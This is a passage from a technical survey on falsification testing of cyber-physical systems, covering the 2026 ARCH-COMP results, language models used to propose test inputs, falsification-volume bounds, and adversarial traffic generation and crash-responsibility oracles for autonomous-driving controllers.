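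Other tree searches change the input partway through a run. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues, in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*, adapted a method from robot motion planning. It picks a target state in a little-explored region, finds a nearby state that an earlier run reached, and continues the simulation from there with a new input. A partial run can be enough to decide whether a requirement is violated. If a quantity has to stay above 1 from 10 to 20 seconds and falls to 0.8 at 15 seconds, the simulation can stop there because the requirement has already been violated.

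Ernst and Fejlek raise two problems with this approach. Many simulators cannot resume from an arbitrary state, so the tool has to rerun each simulation from the beginning. The tree also covers individual states rather than whole histories. If a violation requires a signal to rise to 6 and then fall below −6, the tree may reach the two values on separate branches, which makes the search less likely to combine them in one run. Ernst and Fejlek instead keep a library of complete runs. Their algorithm picks a random target, finds the run that comes closest to it and perturbs that run's input. Because the algorithm doesn't use robustness, a flat robustness score doesn't affect its search.

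FalCAuN, an automata-learning tool, reduces the system to a Mealy machine, a finite diagram of states in which each input leads to an output and a next state. It learns the machine from the simulator's responses to a limited set of inputs. For the simulated car, these are throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325, set every two seconds. A model checker searches the machine exhaustively for a violation, and a simulator run then confirms or refutes it. The same machine can be used to check many requirements. However, FalCAuN may miss what happens between its sampling times, so some of its counterexamples fail an independent check.

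Reinforcement learning builds the input one step at a time. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent observes the system's current output and sets the next input value. The simulator advances by one step, and the agent receives a reward based on robustness. CRLFal works in the same way but uses its causation-based score as the reward. One network chooses the inputs, while another estimates how much reward will follow. (Some agents seek the most likely failure rather than any failure, which is a different problem.)

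### The 2026 competition

Eight tools entered the 2026 ARCH-COMP falsification category. Each team ran its tool ten times per requirement on its own computers, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial, and submitted the inputs it had found. Tanmay Khandait, who also works on one of the tools, Ψ-TaLiRo, replayed the inputs to check that they were within the allowed ranges and broke the requirement. The check rejected some inputs from ARIsTEO because the results file had rounded a throttle angle just below 61.2 degrees up to the forbidden 61.2. It did not yet cover some models, including the F-16 fighter.

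The table gives the average number of simulations in the fixed format for five of the methods. Where a method succeeded in fewer than ten trials, the number of successes comes before the average.

| Requirement | Random sampling | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed stays under 120 for 20 seconds | none | none | 8 runs, 473 | 31 | 1 |
| AT51: the car stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after changing into it | 21 | 14 | 34 | 41 | 36 |
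| AT6b: if the engine stays under 3000 for 30 seconds, speed stays under 50 for 8 | 472 | 4 runs, 982 | 252 | 53 | 9 runs, 317 |
| AFC27: the air–fuel ratio settles soon after a sudden throttle change | none | 6 | 2.5 | not entered | 1.3 |
| CC4: the last two of five cars in a line keep regaining a gap of 8 | none | none | 8 runs, 523 | 8 runs, 44 | not entered |
| CC5: a nested rule about the gaps in the same line of cars | 37 | 33 | 52 | 4.5 | 7 runs, 251 |

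Random sampling is a strong baseline. It found violations of nine of the ten AT requirements in every fixed-format trial, and on AT51 it needed fewer simulations than five of the seven tools. If a fraction *p* of the box violates a requirement, random sampling needs 1/*p* simulations on average, so violations are easy to find when they fill more than a few per cent of the box. Learning a model wastes time on such requirements. On AT53, the rule for third gear, random sampling averaged 1.5 simulations and FlexiFal averaged 75, presumably because FlexiFal first gathers a training set.

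Random search found no violation of AT1 in 15,000 simulations. Full throttle throughout exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so a counterexample needs almost full throttle and almost no braking for most of the 20 seconds. If that meant three throttle settings in the top 5% of their range and one brake setting in the bottom 5%, a random input would qualify about once in 160,000 tries. FalCAuN found a violation in every free-format trial, probably helped by having full throttle (100) and no braking (0) among the few values it can choose.

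The averages in the results tables cover only successful trials, so a tool that often fails can still have a low average. On NN, a requirement for a neural-network controller, ARIsTEO succeeded in 3 of 10 free-format trials and averaged 25 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in all 10 and averaged 39. CRLFal and FlexiFal ran only in the fixed format, and their free-format columns are copies of those results. Ψ-TaLiRo's main entry used Bayesian optimisation on all of a model's requirements at once, with 1,500 simulations shared between them, so its averages are not comparable with those of tools that had 1,500 for each requirement. FReaK, the strongest tool of 2025, did not take part.

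Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others, which seems right for the whole set of models. But CRLFal did very well on the 16 requirements for which it was entered, finding violations of 15 in all ten trials and of CC4 in eight, with a limit of only 100 simulations per trial. All 16 concern just two models, the automatic transmission and the line of cars, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other systems.

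### Language models as proposers

GLLMPro, one of the two new entrants in 2026, uses a large language model (OpenAI's GPT-5) to suggest inputs to try. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the signals, and the scores of earlier attempts. The model returns up to eight candidates, and the tool discards malformed or repeated ones before simulating the rest.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues described a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, in September 2026. It requests one candidate at a time and includes the ten most recent attempts in the prompt. Each attempt is listed with its output at several times and the moment that determined its score. In the near miss on AT1, that moment was at 20 seconds.

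LLM-Falsifier with gpt-5-mini ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties, when compared with the 2025 competition results. On six of them, it needed only one simulation in every run. For AT1, the visible reasoning of a smaller open model included "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." The model then proposed full throttle and no brake throughout.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say that a purely numerical method is nearly incapable of succeeding on the first simulation, because it has no information at that point. In their own comparison, however, FReaK also needed just one simulation in every run on the F-16 requirement. ForeSee did the same in 2026 on AFC29, another fuel-control requirement. A fixed starting guess, such as the middle or a corner of the box, can happen to find a violation in every run. Full throttle with no brake is a corner of the AT1 box,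 so a program that tried the corners first would be a useful baseline.

LLM-Falsifier found no violation of AT51 or AT54, where the score depends on the gear and stays constant over ranges of inputs. On NN, it succeeded in 1 run of 10, at the 97th simulation, while random sampling succeeded in all 10. The NN controller is a neural network that holds a magnet at a commanded position and has to settle quickly whenever the command changes. It is common knowledge that higher throttle means more speed, but there is no comparable knowledge about which sequence of commands will keep this controller from settling in time.

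LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations to save money, while the competition tools could use 1,500. The smaller budget explains only part of the result on NN, because random sampling needed only 39 simulations on average to find a violation. GLLMPro, which could use the full 1,500, found a violation of NN in every fixed-format trial. It needed 158 simulations on average, compared with 277 for random sampling.

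Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed information from the prompt to find out what the model was using. With only numbered inputs, their ranges and the scores, gpt-5-nano needed 25 simulations on average for AT1 and failed in one run of ten. With the signal names and the formula added, it needed 1.4 on average and never failed. Because they added both at once, the experiment does not separate the effect of the names from that of the formula. On CC5, the same information made the results worse: the number of successful runs fell from 10 to 5, and the average rose from 12 simulations to 59. GLLMPro also did badly on CC5, succeeding in 7 runs with an average of 251 simulations, while random sampling succeeded in 10 with an average of 37. These results may occur because a plausible assumption about how the cars behave keeps the model searching in the wrong place.

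The language models may also have seen these benchmarks in training. The formulas have appeared in papers for years, and the competition keeps its benchmark models and results in a public repository. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not list this among the limitations of their method. Memorisation seems unlikely to explain all the results. AT51 and AT54 belong to the same public benchmark as AT1, and the language model failed on them in every run. On NNx, a variant of NN, gpt-5-nano succeeded with its first simulation even when the prompt contained no names or formula, so little in the prompt could have matched its training data. It may instead have succeeded by proposing round values, which random sampling almost never draws. Renaming the signals misleadingly, or using an unpublished benchmark model, would be a better test of memorisation.

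The comparison also has a smaller flaw. It lists random sampling as failing in all ten free-format runs on four requirements, including NNx and the F-16, but according to Khandait and colleagues, nobody ran random sampling on those four in 2025.

Such tools will be most useful where simulations are slow. Each step took gpt-5-mini about 82 seconds on the automatic transmission, which is hard to justify if a simulation takes one second but reasonable if it takes an hour. Both tools used models from 2025, and larger models generally did better in Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tests, so newer ones may well improve on these results.

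### What an unsuccessful search shows

If a search samples uniformly at random and finds no violation in 1,500 simulations, the violating part of the box is probably small. When a fraction *p* of the box violates the requirement, the chance of missing it *n* times in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/n. For 1,500 simulations, this gives 95% confidence that less than 0.2% of the box violates the requirement. The calculation does not apply to a guided search, because its samples are concentrated where low scores are predicted.

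Part-X, the algorithm of Pedrielli and colleagues, is an attempt to get both a guided search and a bound. It proceeds as follows:

1. It simulates some points spread across the box, and more that it picks by expected improvement.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores, which gives a plausible range for the score at every point in the box.
3. If the whole range is below zero everywhere, it classifies the box as violating. If the whole range is above zero everywhere, it classifies the box as satisfying.
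4. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the procedure on each half.

The algorithm spends more simulations on the regions it has classified and reclassifies them if the evidence changes. At the end, it divides the total volume of the violating regions by the volume of the whole box. Pedrielli and colleagues call this ratio the falsification volume. The competition report gives 95% confidence bounds for it, from ten runs with up to 2,000 simulations each. For AT2, a limit on engine speed, the free-format bounds suggest that between 9% and 18% of allowed inputs break the limit.

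The same table shows that the bounds can be badly wrong. CCx requires all five cars in the line to stay more than 7.5 apart for 50 seconds. Part-X found violations in 9 of 10 free-format runs and in all 10 fixed-format runs, yet both bounds are zero in both formats. The table uses scientific notation and includes bounds as small as 0.000027, so rounding does not explain the zeros. Part-X assumes that the score is continuous around each point. Under that assumption, a counterexample with a negative score is surrounded by a small region of other counterexamples, so the volume cannot be exactly zero.

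The likely cause is that Part-X's estimate of the violating volume includes only regions that it classifies as violating throughout. Part-X can find a counterexample in a mostly safe region without dividing that region finely enough to isolate it. In the fixed format, CCx has 20 throttle and 20 brake settings, so halving the search space once along each of the 40 dimensions would produce about a trillion pieces. If the violating volume was estimated as zero in all ten runs, there would be no spread between runs, and both confidence bounds would be zero.

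Random sampling gives an independent estimate of the same share of the box, as long as both methods used the fixed format as the rules require. The estimate is the number of violations divided by the total number of simulations. With ten violations, the estimate should be right to within about a factor of two.

| Requirement (fixed format) | Share of the box estimated from random sampling | Part-X's 95% bounds |
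|---|---|---|
| AT1 | under 0.02% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AT54 | 2.1% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT6a | 0.6% | 5.8% to 19.4% |
| AT52 | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| CCx | 0.07% | 0 to 0 |

The bounds for AT1 and AT54 are consistent with random sampling. For AT6a, another of the conditional speed limits, even the lower bound is about nine times too high. The bounds for AT52 are zero, although about one in 74 random inputs violates the requirement. Khandait and colleagues report the bounds without analysing them in depth.

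A zero bound is most dangerous when the search has also found no violation, because an engineer with no other result might conclude that the system is safe. The F-16 requirement is that an automatic recovery system never lets the aircraft hit the ground, and the search varies only the initial roll, pitch and yaw. Part-X found no crash in ten runs, and both of its bounds are zero. Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser, which belongs to the same toolbox, reported a crash in all ten of its runs, and LLM-Falsifier found one on its first simulation every time.

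Even an accurate bound would describe the share of allowed inputs that cause a failure, not the probability of a failure in use. Fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the allowed inputs violate AT1, but one of them is holding the accelerator to the floor.

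## Generating adversarial traffic

The searches described so far set a few input signals, and a driver could do anything in the permitted range. A search that controls other road users has to set many more values, and most combinations are useless. Setting one vehicle's acceleration and steering ten times a second for eight seconds takes 160 numbers, and five vehicles take 800. A random sequence of steering angles drives a lorry off the road, and a search that rewards only collisions may find a lorry that swerves into the car at the last moment, which no real driver would do.

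The controller also reacts to other vehicles, so a path that hits a car in a recording may miss one that brakes, and a lorry that closes the gap too early gives the car on the slip road time to merge behind it. The main designs differ in how they restrict the adversary to plausible motion and in whether it can respond to the controller during the run.

### Scripts with a few open numbers

The simplest design fixes the scenario and searches over its parameters. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, built a tool called Sim-ATAV to test a car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and vehicles in camera images. In their scenario, the car drives down a one-way street between parked cars while a pedestrian walks out in front of it, crosses and turns back. The search varies 16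 parameters, of which 13 are discrete: the colours and models of five cars, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, and whether there is fog. The other three are the pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of the car under test and one other car. Colours matter because the network may miss an object in some combinations.

A search can't move gradually from a red car to a blue one, so it begins with a *covering array*, a short list of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. With each continuous quantity divided into four levels, 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs, whereas testing every full combination would take about 31 billion. Simulated annealing then adjusts the three continuous quantities, starting from the most promising tests.

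The search minimises |ρ|, the absolute value of the robustness, which leads it to the boundary between passing and failing, where the car barely misses something or touches it at very low speed. Minimising ρ itself would lead towards the worst crash, and crashes were easy to find because the controller was so simple. Tuncali and colleagues ran 20 trials of 200 simulations each. On average, the combined method came closer to the boundary than random sampling, with or without a covering array.

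Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, extended the search to the paths and speeds of other cars. In one scenario, the ego vehicle turns left while another car runs a red light at 10 to 35 metres per second. Collisions were easy to find, but many were uninteresting because the other car was too fast to avoid. They therefore counted a collision as a violation of the requirement only if sensor processing also failed, and the search found such a case after 58 simulations.

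Scripts can still find faults in far more capable software. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. One other vehicle starts in one of eight positions around the ego vehicle. It cuts in, pulls out or keeps its lane while accelerating, braking or holding its speed. A genetic algorithm mutates the position, manoeuvre and initial speed. It chooses which scenarios to keep by scoring each run on the average distance between the vehicles and on how far the ego vehicle strays from the centre and direction of its lane. SafePlanner found 520 failures in 20,635 tests.

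All these searches fix the script and its parameter values before the run starts, so the other vehicle keeps following the script even if the ego vehicle does something unexpected.

### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

A trained adversary chooses each action after observing the effect of the previous one. In *Dynasto* (2026), the adversary observes eight numbers, the position and velocity of each vehicle in two directions, and then changes lane or adjusts its speed. Each episode ends after 40 steps, or earlier if there is a collision. *Dynasto* trains the adversary with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. The reward favours collisions that meet a set of logical conditions for a valid failure, so the adversary cannot rely on reckless driving alone. Training produces a policy and a collection of failures, each stored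 as its starting conditions and the adversary's action at every step.

On the slip road, such a policy could have the lorry speed up and brake whenever the car does, which is hard to write as a script. Training the policy takes a long series of simulations against one controller. The policy also covers only the starting conditions it trained on, which in *Dynasto* are a fixed family.

An adversary can be rewarded for outcomes other than collisions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, an adversary that lowers whatever reward the ego vehicle receives, including reward for progress. It found crashes, as well as runs in which the ego vehicle stalled at an intersection or left its planned path. Under a traffic model, ADV-0's trajectories had lower and more varied likelihoods than those of an earlier generator, CAT. The paper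 presents this as evidence of rare but plausible behaviour. Implausible behaviour would also have low likelihood, so the claim depends on the paper's separate checks of physical plausibility.

### Bending recorded traffic

Another way to keep traffic plausible is to start from a recording and alter it with a model trained on how people drive. The model assigns a probability to each trajectory, which the search can use to separate ordinary lane changes from strange ones. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* describes two predecessors of this approach. AdvSim optimised the other vehicles' trajectories directly to make the planner fail, and the results could be unrealistic. STRIVE (2022) confined the optimisation to motions that are likely under a learned traffic model, but it generated its scenarios in an open loop.

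KING added constraints on how a vehicle can physically move. CAT instead uses a motion predictor to propose several future paths for a recorded vehicle, then picks one that is likely to hit the ego vehicle, judging by how the controller drove in earlier runs. Both methods gain realism by restricting how the adversary can move. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes that optimising only for danger can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism can make the adversary harmless.

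### Guided diffusion

Guided diffusion makes that tension an explicit trade-off. A diffusion model learns to recover recorded trajectories after noise has been added to them. It then generates a new trajectory by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* trains its model on nuPlan, a dataset of 1,500 hours of human driving.

Let q(x) be the probability the model gives to a trajectory x in ordinary traffic, and let E(x) be an "energy" that is low when the trajectory is dangerous. The system samples from

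p(x) ∝ q(x) · e^(−β·E(x)).

Taking logarithms, the likeliest trajectories are those with the lowest value of

−log q(x) + β·E(x).

The first term is for realism and the second is a weighted collision term. At β = 0, the lorry behaves like ordinary traffic. Suppose that in ordinary traffic the lorry is 100 times as likely to hold its speed as to close the gap, and that closing the gap lowers E by 5. At β = 0.5, the lorry is still about eight times as likely to hold its speed as to close the gap. At β = 1, it is about one and a half times as likely to close the gap as to hold its speed.

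Nobody can compute p(x) exactly, so the system approximates it while removing the noise. The model's gradient moves the trajectory towards realistic driving, and the gradient of E moves it towards danger. The system takes 20 steps, most of them late in the process, when little noise remains and the trajectory has taken shape. The guidance changes only the adversary's positions, which determine its braking and turning.

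One of the energies aims directly at a collision:

E(x) = −Σ exp(−t²/2λ_t − d²/2λ_d).

The sum runs over the moments of the planned trajectory. At each moment, t is the time until the two vehicles would be closest if both kept their current velocity, and d is their distance apart at that time. The constants λ_t and λ_d set how quickly the estimated danger falls as t and d increase. An imminent collision contributes −1 and a distant pass almost nothing. Minimising the sum directly tends to produce abrupt collisions that leave the planner no time to react. The system therefore compares the adversary's position with where the ego vehicle will be a little later, so the adversary heads for a future meeting point.

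Other energies prescribe a manoeuvre. The cut-in energy is the adversary's average squared distance from the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. The braking energy penalises the adversary for getting further ahead than a slowing schedule allows. A further term keeps the adversary on the road. The system can also chain manoeuvres, for example by having the adversary brake to close a gap and then cut in. None of the manoeuvre energies includes a collision term, so whether a collision happens depends on how the planner responds.

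The simulation runs in a closed loop with the black-box planner. At each time step, the generator receives the map and the recent motion of every vehicle, predicts how the scene will continue, and alters the adversary's predicted path. A tracking controller turns that path into steering and acceleration. If the planner's car brakes, the generator plans the adversary's next path from the updated scene.

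The researchers tested the existing Diffusion Planner and their modified version, SSDS-DP, with the combined cut-in and braking manoeuvre. They used 25 scenes, picked by hand from 1,118. In each cell of the table, the value without an adversary comes first.

| Measure | Diffusion Planner | SSDS-DP |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault | 4%, then 23% | 4%, then 26% |
| Overall nuPlan score | 80.5, then 67.3 | 84.7, then 54.0 |
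| Runs with a comfortable ride | 70%, then 61% | 83%, then 78% |
| Adversary's realism deviation (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The planner that scored better in ordinary traffic lost more under attack, but with 25 scenes, the difference between 23% and 26% is less than one scene. The researchers also acknowledge that picking scenes by hand may have introduced bias. In the cut-in and braking scenes, both planners relied on braking and did not try to steer around the adversary. Both are diffusion models trained on nuPlan, like the generator, so a different kind of planner might perform quite differently.

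Realism deviation compares the adversary's speeds, accelerations and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) with those of normal driving. The values are similar to those reported for SafeSim, an earlier diffusion-based generator. This is a fairly weak test of plausibility, because a lorry can accelerate and brake normally but still do so at the wrong moment every time. The researchers ran no competing generator on these scenes, so the results show that guided diffusion can make these planners fail, but not that it does so better than CAT would.

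### Choosing the crash before the motion

With several adversaries, a collision can be hard to interpret. If three cars hit the ego vehicle at once, an engineer learns little about what the controller did wrong. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by selecting the type of crash and which vehicle should cause it before generating any motion.

The input is a nine-second recorded scene. A risk formula shortlists the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle. A language model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 1,500 examples, then picks a collision type, such as a cut-in or a rear-end crash, and a place and time window for it. It assigns one vehicle to cause the collision and up to two others to support it, for instance by blocking the lane the ego vehicle might escape into. A motion predictor, rather than the language model, proposes 32 trajectories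 for each vehicle, and the system ranks them by how well they fit the plan. Filters reject trajectories that leave the road, run red lights or exceed physical limits, and scenarios in which a supporting vehicle touches the ego vehicle.

If the controller avoids the danger, the system tries again, up to five times, using the path the ego vehicle actually took. If the vehicle braked early, the system delays the danger to leave less room for braking. If it swerved, the system blocks the side more firmly.

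Wang and colleagues compared KG-ASG with earlier generators in two settings. The ego vehicle replays a fixed path in one, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning drives it in the other. "Rule" is a rule-based baseline, and SEAL and SAGE are other recent generators. The penalties are from the replay setting, and lower is better.

| Generator | Collisions, replayed car | Collisions, learned driver | Penalty for unnatural motion | Penalty for crossing lines |
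|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 100% | 65.6% | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| CAT | 91.4% | 30.3% | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| SAGE | 76.2% | 28.4% | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| SEAL | 63.9% | 31.4% | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| KING | 40.9% | 19.1% | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| KG-ASG | 92.6% | 39.0% | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The figures for the other generators come from their own papers, which used similar but not identical conditions, and Wang and colleagues advise against reading the table as a strict ranking. KG-ASG's adversaries stay within their lanes and closely match natural driving speeds, but their accelerations are less natural than CAT's.

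The 92.6% success rate also comes from a version that enforces traffic rules but not physical limits, and 89.8% of that version's scenarios exceeded the acceleration limit. Adding the physical filter cut that share to 13.0% and barely changed the success rate (92.4%), which is the more useful result. Even with the filter, 19.4% of scenarios exceeded the limit on sideways acceleration, although Wang and colleagues describe the limits as hard constraints.

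The language model's contribution is less clear. Without it, and with the same number of vehicles, the success rate was 93.0%, but several vehicles hit the ego vehicle in 43.6% of scenarios, compared with none for the full system. The full system also has filters that forbid such collisions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the language model's effect. Another result suggests that the filters account for much of the benefit. With the fully trained language model, 68.8% of scenarios were valid without the filters and 92.2% with them. In a valid scenario, the intended vehicle alone causes the crash and breaks no traffic rules.

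The retries helped against controllers that react. Over 500 scenes, they raised the collision rate from 47.4% to 55.4% for a standard car-following controller and from 39.0% to 53.0% for one called Expert. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts rather than from using the controller's response. Wang and colleagues do not report a version that retried five times without using the response, which would separate the two effects.

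### Scenarios from a written prompt

A language model can also write the script itself. *PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description, such as a car going straight while another turns left across its path. It retrieves similar examples from a collection based on recordings of urban intersections. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then writes the scene in a small formal language that covers the road layout, the starting positions and each vehicle's behaviour. The system checks the result against the description, generates several versions and keeps the one most consistent with the rest, which it converts into Python code for a simple driving simulator.

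On a test set of six scenes, the scripts scored 80 with the checking and voting and 65 without them, on a scale for accuracy and completeness. The test set is small, but the full system scored higher on every scene.

The language model only sets up the scenario, and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, then trains the adversary to cause a collision. PCASim's adversaries collided with the ego vehicle in 70.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for an earlier generator based on human driving data. The rate ranged from 57% when the ego vehicle was changing lanes to 80% when it was turning. For realism, the system smooths the trajectories and checks how closely in time the vehicles pass each other, but the researchers report no single realism score alongside the collision rate. The simulator uses a simplified model of vehicle motion, and the researchers list weak reasoning about traffic rules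 as a limitation of the system.

### What a collision rate leaves out

PCASim's 70.8% collision rate and KG-ASG's 39.0% against a learned driver can barely be used to judge which generator is better, because PCASim's ego vehicle had not yet trained against the adversary, and the scenes and simulators were different. A collision rate depends on the controller as well as the generator. KG-ASG's own rate falls from 92.6% when the ego vehicle replays a fixed path to 39.0% when a learned driver controls it.

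The easiest way to raise the collision rate is to stop requiring realism. The rule-based baseline hit the replayed car every time, and its penalty for unnatural motion rose from 5.6 to 113.7 against the learned driver. A high rate may also come from crashes that no controller could have avoided.

Open-loop collision rates can be a misleading measure of which scenes are useful for training. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), the DiffusionDrive planner was trained on adversarial scenes that did not target any particular planner. Of all the training sets tried, this one gave it the lowest collision rate on an open-loop adversarial test. In closed-loop simulation, however, it crashed in 38.8% of runs, up from 37.5% before the extra training.

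Even a fair closed-loop crash rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) tested three controllers against a diffusion-based adversary. LG and the standard car-following formula IDM both crashed in 51.4% of cases, but in noticeably different ways. BITS, which is partly learned, crashed in only 25.7%, but its average collision speed was 19.7 metres per second, about ten times that of the other two. Which controller is safest therefore depends on how much worse a fast crash is than a slow one.

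Some failures are not collisions. Of the 520 failures that Kim and colleagues found in Apollo, at most 113 were collisions. In the rest, the car stopped and did not move again, or did not complete its task. A generator judged only on collisions would get no credit for finding these failures.

### Many finds, few faults

Once a search has found one way to make the car crash, small changes to that scenario usually produce more crashes that score just as well. A trained adversary has a similar problem because it learns the most rewarding action in each situation and repeats it. A search on the slip road could return a thousand collisions in which the lorry accelerates just as the car pulls out.

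Kim and colleagues sorted Apollo's 520 failures into 156 distinct cases using the system's internal messages and the simulator's data, then traced those by hand to 15 causes. The four most common causes accounted for 275 failures, more than half. Another 50 came from a single fault in rerouting and turning. In the example they analysed, Apollo did not plan a lane change because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart, above its limit of 3.8. Finding the same fault repeatedly shows that it is easy to trigger, but the 520 failures give an engineer only 15 causes to investigate.

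Researchers have no common way of counting failures. Of the 32 testing methods that Zhong and colleagues compared in 2021, seven counted every failure separately, including all three that used deep reinforcement learning. Six relied on the researchers' own judgement of which failures were different. Most of the other methods that counted distinct failures compared the inputs, which can count one fault several times if different colours or speeds trigger it.

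*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) measures the variety of generated collisions. Its scores include the standard deviation of where collisions occur on the ego vehicle and the standard deviation of collision speed. A generator whose collisions always occur at the same corner and the same speed scores close to zero on both. A high score is harder to interpret, because collisions split evenly between the front and rear bumpers give about the largest possible spread in location even if there are only two kinds of crash.

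Restarting the search elsewhere is a simple remedy. The 2018 version of Sim-ATAV ran at most 50 simulations for each starting test before moving to the next most promising one. KG-ASG and the diffusion system can instead produce variety by targeting a cut-in in one scenario and sudden braking in the next. They can only target collision types and manoeuvres that someone has already described, so a less directed search is still needed to find others.

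## Deciding whether a failure counts against the controller

An unrestricted adversary can always cause a crash, so some of the failures a search reports may reveal nothing about the controller. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) use the term *false rejection* for the error of failing the ego vehicle in a situation it could not have handled within its normal capabilities, such as its maximum braking.

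To prevent false rejection, the oracle has to identify avoidable failures, meaning those that a competent controller with the same vehicle could have prevented. Researchers use several methods to do this, and different methods can classify the same crash differently.

### Twenty metres or thirty

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, reacts after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

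15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the car can stop with 3.75 metres to spare, so a collision counts against the controller. If the obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision but can reduce the impact speed to about 8.7 metres per second, so the run may still show whether the controller braked properly.

These verdicts assume that the car only brakes, and they depend on its reaction time. The car could also steer. It has 0.83 seconds between reacting and reaching an obstacle 20 metres away, and a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared would move it about 1.4 metres in that time. That might be enough to miss a pedestrian at the edge of the lane, but not a stopped lorry. With a reaction time of 1 second, the stopping distance is 33.75 metres, so braking no longer avoids the obstacle at 30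 metres. The calculation therefore has to use the reaction time of a competent controller, because otherwise a controller could be excused for a collision that its own slow reaction caused.

The starting speed also matters. At 12 metres per second the car needs only 18 metres to stop and would do so before the nearer obstacle. If that obstacle is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, a careful driver might have slowed down before anyone was visible. A calculation that begins when the pedestrian appears takes the car's speed as given, so it cannot detect that the car was approaching the van too fast.

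### Limits on the adversary

Most traffic generators limit what the adversary can do. These limits rule out a lorry that swerves into the car at the last moment, but they don't determine whether a crash was avoidable. A pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead at walking pace is within any reasonable limit on human motion, whether or not the car can stop in time.

Strict limits can also remove useful tests. A driver who runs a red light breaks the law, but the ego vehicle may have plenty of time to stop. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) includes drivers who run red lights at high speed among the situations that Waymo's cars should be able to respond to.

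### Looking for an escape

A more direct check uses the ego vehicle's *reachable set*, which contains every state the vehicle could be in at a given moment, given its limits on braking, acceleration and steering. An engineer removes the states that would put it off the road or in contact with something. If no states remain at some moment, the crash was unavoidable. In the 20-metre example without steering, even a car braking as hard as it can reaches the obstacle after 1.56 seconds, so no states remain after that.

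Exact reachable sets are hard to compute for a realistic car, so tools usually approximate them. If the approximation is too large, an empty set still proves that the crash was unavoidable, but a non-empty one does not prove that the car could have avoided it.

Another option is to fix the adversary's motion and run a second search for ego-vehicle actions that avoid the crash. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier generators that do this, STRIVE and A2CoST. If the second search finds a safe path, that shows the car could have avoided the crash given that particular motion, although an adversary that reacts might have blocked the path. If the search finds nothing, an escape may still exist.

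The main weakness of the second search is that it has access to the adversary's next actions. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) show how much this information can matter in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. They built a computer model of a human driver and tested it on scenarios from a driving-simulator study, in which an oncoming car suddenly steers towards the driver's lane. In the variant where the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs.

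Schumann and colleagues then removed the model's uncertainty about the other car's future path. This version steered early and avoided every collision, so an escape existed. But they point out that early steering was better only in hindsight. If the oncoming driver had turned back into the correct lane, the same swerve could have caused a crash. Counting every collision with a known escape against the controller would favour controllers that risk relying on one prediction.

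### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) judges the ego vehicle by whether it followed the rules, rather than by whether the crash was avoidable. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) translated the RSS rules for motorway driving into STL.

A situation is unsafe under RSS only if two vehicles are too close both lengthways and sideways. Cars travelling side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthways, but the sideways gap keeps them safe. Once both distances are unsafe, the ego vehicle has a short reaction time during which it must not accelerate beyond a set limit. If the lengthways distance became unsafe last, it must then brake at no less than a minimum rate until the situation is safe again. If the sideways distance became unsafe last, it must instead control its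 sideways motion and stay close to its current position across the road.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues left the other cars almost unconstrained in their simulations, and they note that this makes worst cases "not always meaningful". Their formula restricts only the ego vehicle, so a crash is not a counterexample if the ego vehicle responded properly. Engineers can also get a first idea of what went wrong from the part of the formula that a run violates.

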